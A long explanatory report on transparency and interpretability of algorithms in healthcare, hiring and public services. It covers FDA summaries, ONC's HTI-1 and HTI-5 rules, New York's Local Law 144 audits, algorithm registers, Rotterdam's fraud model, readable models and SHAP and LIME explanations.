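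In the main reply to these studies, Diab and Lotter (2025) argue that public summaries understate what the FDA reviews, so a low score reflects how much was published, not how rigorous the evidence was. Some critics have openly judged rigour from the summaries. *The illusion of safety* (2025), for example, used the FDA's public documents to assess both the transparency and the rigour of the evidence, and raised "urgent questions about the adequacy of current oversight". Lin and colleagues likewise describe the summaries as presenting the evidence on which the FDA based its decisions, but if Diab and Lotter are right, the summaries present only part of it.

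Their objection to the inference seems correct. Any company that tested its product knows how many people were in the test. When 368 summaries omit the sample size, somebody most likely left it out, and the omission is little evidence of the test's quality. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* also concedes that the summaries may lack some information that particular groups need.

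The European figures also give some indirect support to the idea that companies know a good deal that they don't publish. In the pilot with three medical tools, the developers answered in confidence and their tools scored between 59% and 67%, about twice the median for the 14 products that Fehr and colleagues later graded from public documents. The comparison is loose because the products and many of the questions were different.

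The reply is much weaker for patient outcomes. The 510(k) route doesn't require outcome trials, which are expensive, and a company whose trial showed that its product saved lives would have strong reason to advertise the result. The FDA's files are therefore unlikely to contain dozens of successful but unpublicised outcome trials. It is more plausible that unfavourable results have gone unpublished, but those would hardly reassure a hospital. It is harder to say whether undisclosed subgroup results exist, since a company may have the necessary data without ever having compared the groups.

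A confidential file is transparent only to the FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight is weak, but they complain that clinicians, health systems and patients cannot judge for themselves whether a device improves care. Diab and Lotter's argument doesn't answer that complaint, and in one respect strengthens it, because if the FDA already holds the information, publishing more of it would require no new research. Companies would probably object that some of it is a trade secret.

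Someone with access to the full files could test the argument by grading a sample of them on the 17 ACTR categories. If devices that score 3 on their public summaries scored 14 on their files, the problem would be almost entirely that the information isn't published. A score of 5 on the files would give critics of the FDA's rigour a much stronger case.

### The tools inside health records

Many of the AI tools that hospitals use never go through FDA device review. Electronic health record software often includes tools that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. These tools can perform badly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, used at more than half of US hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

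Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software, has set disclosure rules for these tools. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. ONC could therefore reach nearly every hospital without regulating hospitals directly.

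ONC's HTI-1 rule took effect for predictive tools in January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they offered. These included who built and funded the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how its developer had validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The duty applied to any tool the developer supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*.

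According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on screen, by drilling down or through a link. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could therefore check whether a sepsis alert had been trained on data from similar patients. Most of the FDA summaries in the studies above would not have contained that information.

In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed to abolish them. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. By then ONC had retreated from some of its wider plans for the certification programme (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it kept this part. The rule removes the display of source attributes, the duty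 to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, so the HTI-1 duty is still in force in early December.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, which also removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven.

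The first reason is plausible. But a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the descriptions, and some argued that clinicians were never the main readers and that the descriptions were needed by the hospital staff who buy software, approve its use and monitor its safety. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert has good reason to read about training data, even if a nurse on a night shift has no time to. ONC's evidence about bedside use doesn't answer this objection, but a count of how often such committees consulted the descriptions would.

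The closest evidence on how hospitals handle these tools comes from *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 22 studies relevant to the governance of AI in US hospitals. The review found too little continuous monitoring, failures to check for bias in subgroups, and large differences in hospitals' capacity to oversee AI. Hospitals with weak oversight may well have ignored the source attributes, but they are also the least able to obtain the same information themselves.

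ONC's appeal to the FDA is weaker because many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic points out that the only remaining federal protection for those tools is the rule against discrimination. A hospital that wants the 31 facts after December 28 will have to demand them in its contract with the software company. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital will find it harder.

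Some of the most useful information about a tool appears only once it is in use, so a list of source attributes cannot include it. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that in the first three months Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI companies, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and did not announce it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%.

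## How much is disclosed in hiring and public services?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen job candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The law places this duty on the employers that use the tools, whereas the FDA's summaries describe the products that manufacturers sell. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, and list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Employers can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

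The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is therefore exempt.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. The rules illustrate it with a tool that screens CVs and schedules interviews. These are four of the 14 groups in the example:

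| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. If one fewer Black man had got an interview, the ratio for Black men would have been 0.797. The ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, but one more interview would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. That is reasonable with 17 people, but here it would remove the only ratio below 0.8 from the published results.

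Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The audit also doesn't have to test whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people by lottery would produce ratios close to 1.00 for every large group. For tools that give each candidate a score, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish reassuring ratios even if one group rarely scored that high. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the hiring process around it, and how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

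### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audit reports and notices required under New York City's Local Law 144, a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

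The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can't count the employers that fail to comply, because they can't tell which employers the law applies to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

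Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began. Employers have a clear incentive to withhold low ratios, which could help someone sue for discrimination. A lawsuit may cost an employer far more than the fines, for which Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Still, 18 employers are a small sample, and the study drew mainly on companies that hire Cornell students.

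None of the reports that did exist explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tools used. An applicant can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and at first relied on complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the city council that the agency had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had been given no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

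A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform, suggested another reason for the lack of complaints. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the DCWP, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The DCWP had also checked 32 companies and flagged one issue, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026).

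Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency now has more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If companies still need that advice more than three years after enforcement began, some of them may not know whether the law applies to them.

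### Registers of government algorithms

New York has no central collection of employers' audits, so the students had to search one website at a time. A public register solves that problem for government systems by putting descriptions of them in one place, but it still depends on organisations to report what they use. City & State (2026) reported in August that the state Comptroller had found the same weakness in New York City's oversight of its own agencies' AI tools.

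The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a two-tier form, with a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts. The records describe the training data, the underlying technology, risk management and the role of trained staff in decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*.

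In 2025, filing became mandatory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers), but not for local councils. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met a target of publishing records for all in-scope tools identified by March 2025, and that the register held 125 records by April 2026. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and covered only tools the government had identified, so departments could meet it without publishing records for any tools they had overlooked.

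The Dutch Algorithm Register is more than ten times larger. On June 5, 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 affiliated organisations. It listed 41 of the algorithms as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" and the rest, just over half, as "other algorithms". In one entry, the healthcare inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it prioritise new care providers for supervision. The entry gives the algorithm's category, its status (in use) and the type of impact assessment (data protection).

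Dutch ministries agreed to have at least their high-risk algorithms in the register by 2025, according to the health ministry (Ministerie van VWS). Registering impactful algorithms has taken longer. In a 2025 letter, the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and had dealt with 39, which produced 35 published entries. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) planned to register all of its impactful algorithms by July 1, 2026.

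Nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms missing from the register. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, said that only 2% of the estimated number of impactful government algorithms had been published. That percentage depends on how accurate the estimated total is. If it was roughly right, the register would have had to grow about fifty-fold to be complete. It grew by 40% in the 11 months to June 2026.

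The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much a city uses algorithms. Amsterdam lists 69, Utrecht 45, and Eindhoven, one of the country's largest cities, only 6. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, lists 13, probably because it has been more diligent about filing.

The quality of entries varies too. In 2023 the Algoritmeregister, as the register is known in Dutch, commissioned interviews with 50 people. Their requests included fewer empty or badly completed fields and publication of the code. The government later told the lower house of parliament that it had asked its own audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

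Australia's experience suggests that making disclosure compulsory isn't enough. Government bodies there have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Outsiders have rarely been able to examine a government system closely enough to see what a register entry would leave out. One exception is a model that the consultancy Accenture built for the city of Rotterdam. It scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate.

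The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for a government algorithm, making more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how Rotterdam became the newsroom's main case, partly by luck, because officials there accidentally sent reporters key information.

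Some flagged recipients only had to show documents such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of benefits altogether.

With the model and data, the reporters could reconstruct the system and test it. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate, according to their WIRED article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. A register entry can show that a model uses gender, but finding out whether being a woman raises the score, and by how much, requires the model itself. Anyone who has it can enter two recipients who differ only in gender and compare the results.

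A good entry could still have given some warning. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the biases were identifiable before the city used the model, from its categories and the history of the Dutch welfare system. That is a good argument for publishing a full list of inputs, but such a list can only raise suspicions, because an input may matter much more or less than it appears to. For instance, the invented lender's formula includes a short credit history, which never changes a decision.

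Rotterdam could not have disclosed the size of the bias. The city told reporters that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An entry admitting this would have been very informative to anyone who read it.

The city had paused the model in 2021, before the journalists published anything. External auditors had found that some of its data risked producing biased results. They also found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

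### What the documents can't tell the people they concern

New York's audits and the two registers mostly show that an organisation has produced a document about a system, but the people affected want to know about their own case. In the city's example, a Black applicant who didn't get an interview could look up the audit and learn that the tool selected 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white ones. That might give her grounds for suspicion, but she still wouldn't know her own score, whether the tool had misread her CV, or what would have got her an interview.

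A welfare recipient in Rotterdam needed to know whether the model had flagged them, which facts in their file had raised the score, and whether those facts were correct. A register has one entry for the whole system, so it can't include these details for each of 30,000 people, and it shouldn't, because they are personal data.

Registers are more useful to journalists, researchers and regulators, who have to know that a system exists before they can ask for its code. A better place to inform recipients would be the letter announcing the investigation, which could explain that a model had selected them and which facts had counted most. Officials' concern that this would help fraudsters avoid detection may be a good reason to keep the exact weights secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the model's involvement from someone whose investigation is already over.

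## When is a model simple enough to read?

Journalists could work out what raised a Rotterdam recipient's score only after they obtained the model. If the city had used an interpretable model, it could have printed the entire model in a register entry. Most interpretable models take one of four forms.

### Points, rules, weights and curves

A points table assigns whole-number points to facts about a case, and a second table converts the total into a risk. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, used the records of 150,000 borrowers to build a points table that predicts who will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

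| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Card use | 1 for each 10% of the limit, up to 15 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 |
| At least one property loan | −1 |
| Any earlier payment 30 or more days late | 9 |

A 40-year-old who uses 80% of her limit, has eight credit lines, no property loan and one late payment scores 8 + 1 + 9 = 18, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 37.1%. The estimate jumps sharply between some scores. It is 2.8% at 9 points and 14.0% at 10, so if someone with 9 points opens an eighth credit line, their estimated risk becomes five times as high.

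A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits the case decides it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest.

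A sparse linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. "Sparse" means that most of the weights are zero, so most inputs don't affect the total. The points table above is a sparse linear model with whole-number weights.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published one that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Its curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90, and then levels off, which no single weight could express. The model also has a few terms for pairs of inputs:

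Total = baseline + f(age) + f(heart rate) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A reader finds the patient's value on each curve, reads off the height and adds up the heights. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), so a total of 0 means 50% and a total of −2.2 means about 10%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

### Counting what a reader has to follow

Researchers mostly measure readability by counting a model's parts. For linear models, the measure is often the number of nonzero weights, according to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019). For rule lists, researchers count the rules and the conditions in each. The program that produced Rudin's rule list adds a fixed penalty for each rule during training. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

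| | Invented lender | Credit points table | Arrest rule list | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 | 5 | 3 | 46 |
| Terms or rules | 2 | 5 | 3 | 56 |
| Interactions | 1 | 0 | 2 rules combine two inputs | 10 |
| Steps by hand | 6 | 10 | up to 5 | more than 100 |

A step here is one lookup, sum or comparison. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. The pneumonia model is far over that limit, although each of its curves is easy to read.

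The invented lender's model has fewer inputs than the credit points table, but it is harder to read because of its one interaction, between late payment and card use. In the points table, an earlier late payment adds nine points for every applicant, while in the lender's formula the effect of a late payment depends on card use. Splitting the interaction's 40 points evenly between the two inputs would turn the formula into a plain points table, but it would also produce wrong decisions. An applicant with a late payment and a short history would score 55 and be turned down, although under the real model she scores 35 and is approved.

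Interactions of this kind are common in modern credit models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that a conventional scorecard scores each characteristic separately, while boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, can make the effect of card use depend on payment history and the age of the credit file. A reader can check all three pairs formed by three inputs, but the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs. The additive model uses ten of those pairs and lists them.

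The lender's decisions are simpler than its scores. A single rule, "refuse anyone with both a late payment and high card use", reproduces all eight decisions in the table. But the rule holds only at the current threshold of 45. At 55, a short history would matter too.

These counts are only stand-ins for readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also uses them, but warns that they don't allow a fair comparison between different forms of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. They clearly aren't, since the second additive model that Caruana and colleagues built, for hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody will read that many curves, so the team showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk and conceded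 that these give an incomplete account. Only experiments can establish whether people make better decisions with a shorter model.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another program in the study learned readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

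The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The hospital needed to know how patients would do without the care they had received, but the data recorded how they did with it. Sending asthmatics home because of their good survival rate would have deprived them of the treatment that produced it.

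The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. It could probably have corrected the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by retraining them without that input, but it had no way of knowing what else they had learned. The logistic regression model had picked up the same pattern, but someone could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients, training their additive model on 9,847 of them and testing it on the rest. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original study had missed these two because its rule-learning program never produced a rule about them. The old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical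 Applications Such As Health Care*.

The researchers found a different problem with the curve for heart rate. The curve showed nothing useful between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered 0 for anyone whose heart rate seemed normal, and 91% of patients had a 0.

The asthma example is probably the best evidence that readable models are useful in practice. It depends, though, on a reader who knows enough to spot the error. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but a false pattern that matched doctors' expectations could go unnoticed however closely they read the model.

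### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. A black box can be a model too complicated for anyone to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument rests on the claim that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. If so, a black box is harder to understand and little or no more accurate. Adding an explanation afterwards can't make up for this, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it.

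Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting those improved performance much more.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list is also less vulnerable to clerical errors. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

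The comparison is good evidence that the extra factors added little in Broward County. It is weaker evidence against complex machine learning, because COMPAS isn't a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. A tie between the two models also doesn't show that either is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

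Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black-box model wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Where readable models fall short

Rudin's claim about accuracy covers structured data, but much of the evidence in medicine and public services consists of scans, letters and case notes. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, but argues that parts of such systems can still be made interpretable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. For cases such as benefit claims, the paper proposes a compromise in which a language model would extract facts like income and residency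 from the documents, and a readable network of probabilities would use them to calculate eligibility. Leonelli admits that extracting the facts is the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misread a payslip, the network would calculate eligibility correctly but from the wrong income.

A model can be easy to read even if its inputs aren't meaningful. Rudin mentions a 1928 points table for predicting parole violations. Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the table gave people points for being a "ne'er do well", which is an insult. Chi and Birbil's credit table has a milder version of the problem, because it merges three records of late payment into a single yes or no. Someone who was once 30 days late gets the same nine points as someone who has repeatedly been 90 days late.

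The most important objection for fairness is that a short model can depend on characteristics that aren't among its inputs. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. The interpretable model left out sensitive characteristics, but its disparate-impact ratio for a marginalised group was still 0.67, probably because some permitted inputs correlate with membership of the group. This ratio compares groups' success rates, like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. Comparing outcomes by group revealed a disparity that reading the weights would have missed. A neural network on the same data did even worse, at 0.58, so the result is not a good argument for black boxes. Reweighting the data before training raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 with a small loss of accuracy, and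 a correction made during training achieved 0.84.

Correlated inputs also make a model harder to repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the remaining curves. If a hospital deleted asthma and retrained the model, part of the same misleading pattern could move to wheezing, another of the 46 inputs. Even without such problems, two equally accurate readable models can disagree about the same person.

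### How much accuracy is lost?

Most comparisons use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a credit model, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In Alcarva's study, the interpretable model was a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.734, and the neural network reached 0.792. Out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad applicant, the neural network would rank 58 more correctly, which is a substantial difference for a lender. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for approving a loan, so it can't show how many good applicants the lender would wrongly refuse.

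Two medical studies from November 2026 found much smaller gaps. Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, predicted deaths in intensive care with a points table whose thresholds and points came from the data. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, predicted which patients doctors would admit, using an additive model with ten interactions and data from 387,407 emergency visits.

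| Study | Logistic regression | More flexible readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults (Alcarva) | 0.734 | not tested | 0.792 |
| Intensive care deaths (Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues) | 0.775 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| Emergency admissions (Şakiroğlu and Çolak) | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.821 |

In both medical studies, logistic regression did much worse than the black box, but a readable model with curves or thresholds closed 84% of the gap in intensive care and 95% in the emergency department. Most of the gap therefore came from logistic regression's use of straight lines rather than from its readability. Alcarva's gap of 0.058 may have the same cause, since logistic regression was the only readable model in the comparison.

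A large caveat to the intensive care result is that the researchers had to exclude 90% of stays because measurements were missing, and the remaining patients were far more likely to die (17.0%, against 4.5% of those excluded). An older points table, based on one that experts devised in 1996, scored only 0.751 on the same patients, so a readable model can also be less accurate simply because it is out of date.

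*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets and found almost no difference in performance between an additive model and boosted trees. The additive model had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two boosted-tree methods. Without the 16 synthetic datasets, the better of the two boosted-tree methods leads by about 0.001, which is also too small to matter in practice. The study's own, more compact models scored 0.006 to 0.014 below the leaders, so requiring a short model lowers performance slightly.

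Older credit research found larger losses. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which those that combine many models gained 0.03 to 0.05. With little data, though, a flexible model may have no advantage. In one of Chi and Birbil's tests, on the survival of 306 breast cancer patients, a boosted-tree model had an AUC of 0.930 on the patients it had learned from but only 0.666 on new ones. Their points table scored 0.662 on new patients, and plain logistic regression scored 0.684.

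A readable model usually loses negligible accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts and the model can use curves or thresholds and a few interactions. The loss can be considerable if the model is limited to straight lines or must fit on a card. A lender that cites a gap like Alcarva's to justify a neural network should first have to try an additive model, roughly as Rudin's milder rule would require.

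## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

A lender that keeps its neural network has to explain refusals with a separate method, and the explanations may not match what the network did. Researchers check this by changing a case's details, running the model again and comparing the new output with what the explanation implied. There are many versions of this test, and which explanation scores best often depends on the version used. The invented lender's model is small enough that we can show why by hand.

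### Two ways to divide a score

The denied applicant scored 75, which is 65 points higher than the reference profile. A feature attribution has to divide those 65 points among her late payment, high card use and short credit history.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here, the method starts with the reference profile, switches its three facts to the applicant's one at a time, and credits each fact with the points its switch adds. A short history always adds 25. Of late payment and high card use, the one switched first adds nothing and the one switched second adds 40, so the method averages each fact's credit over all six possible orders.

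| Order of switching | Late payment (L) | High card use (U) | Short history (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, U, H | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| L, H, U | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| H, L, U | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| U, L, H | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| U, H, L | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| H, U, L | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| **Average** | **20** | **20** | **25** |

For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

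Here v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S have switched, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on these values. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the shares add up to the difference being explained, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The number of sets doubles with every extra input. A model with 46 inputs, like the pneumonia model, has about 70 trillion, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

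SHAP usually compares a case with the average over many people instead of a single reference profile. If the eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 32.5, and the denied applicant would be 42.5 points above it. Late payment and high card use would then get 15 points each and short history 12.5. Short history therefore has the smallest share in this comparison, although it has the largest when the same model and applicant are compared with the single profile.

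LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, calculates its numbers differently. It creates variants of the case by switching off some of its features, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

For the lender there are only eight variants. If they all count equally, LIME gives 20, 20 and 25, the same as the Shapley values. If each mark switched off halves a variant's weight, late payment and high card use get 26.7 each and rank above short history. If nearly all the weight goes to the variants closest to the applicant, the result approaches 40, 40 and 25. The person running LIME chooses how fast the weight falls, and that choice determines which reason comes first here. Lundberg and Lee also found the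 one set of weights that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values for any model.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that people who publish attributions should state theirs. They cite research by Krishna and colleagues in which two methods' explanations of the same prediction typically had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

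It also matters whether the method explains the score or the decision. Short history has the largest Shapley value for the score, although it never changes the lender's decision. When the Shapley values are calculated for the decision, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, they are ½ for late payment, ½ for high card use and 0 for short history.

### Scoring an explanation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions. If late payment's share is 20, switching it off should lower the score by 20. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of such predictions over a chosen set of changes I to the inputs:

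Infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

In this formula, f(x) is the score of the original case, f(x − I) is the score after the change, and φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts. A lower result is better.

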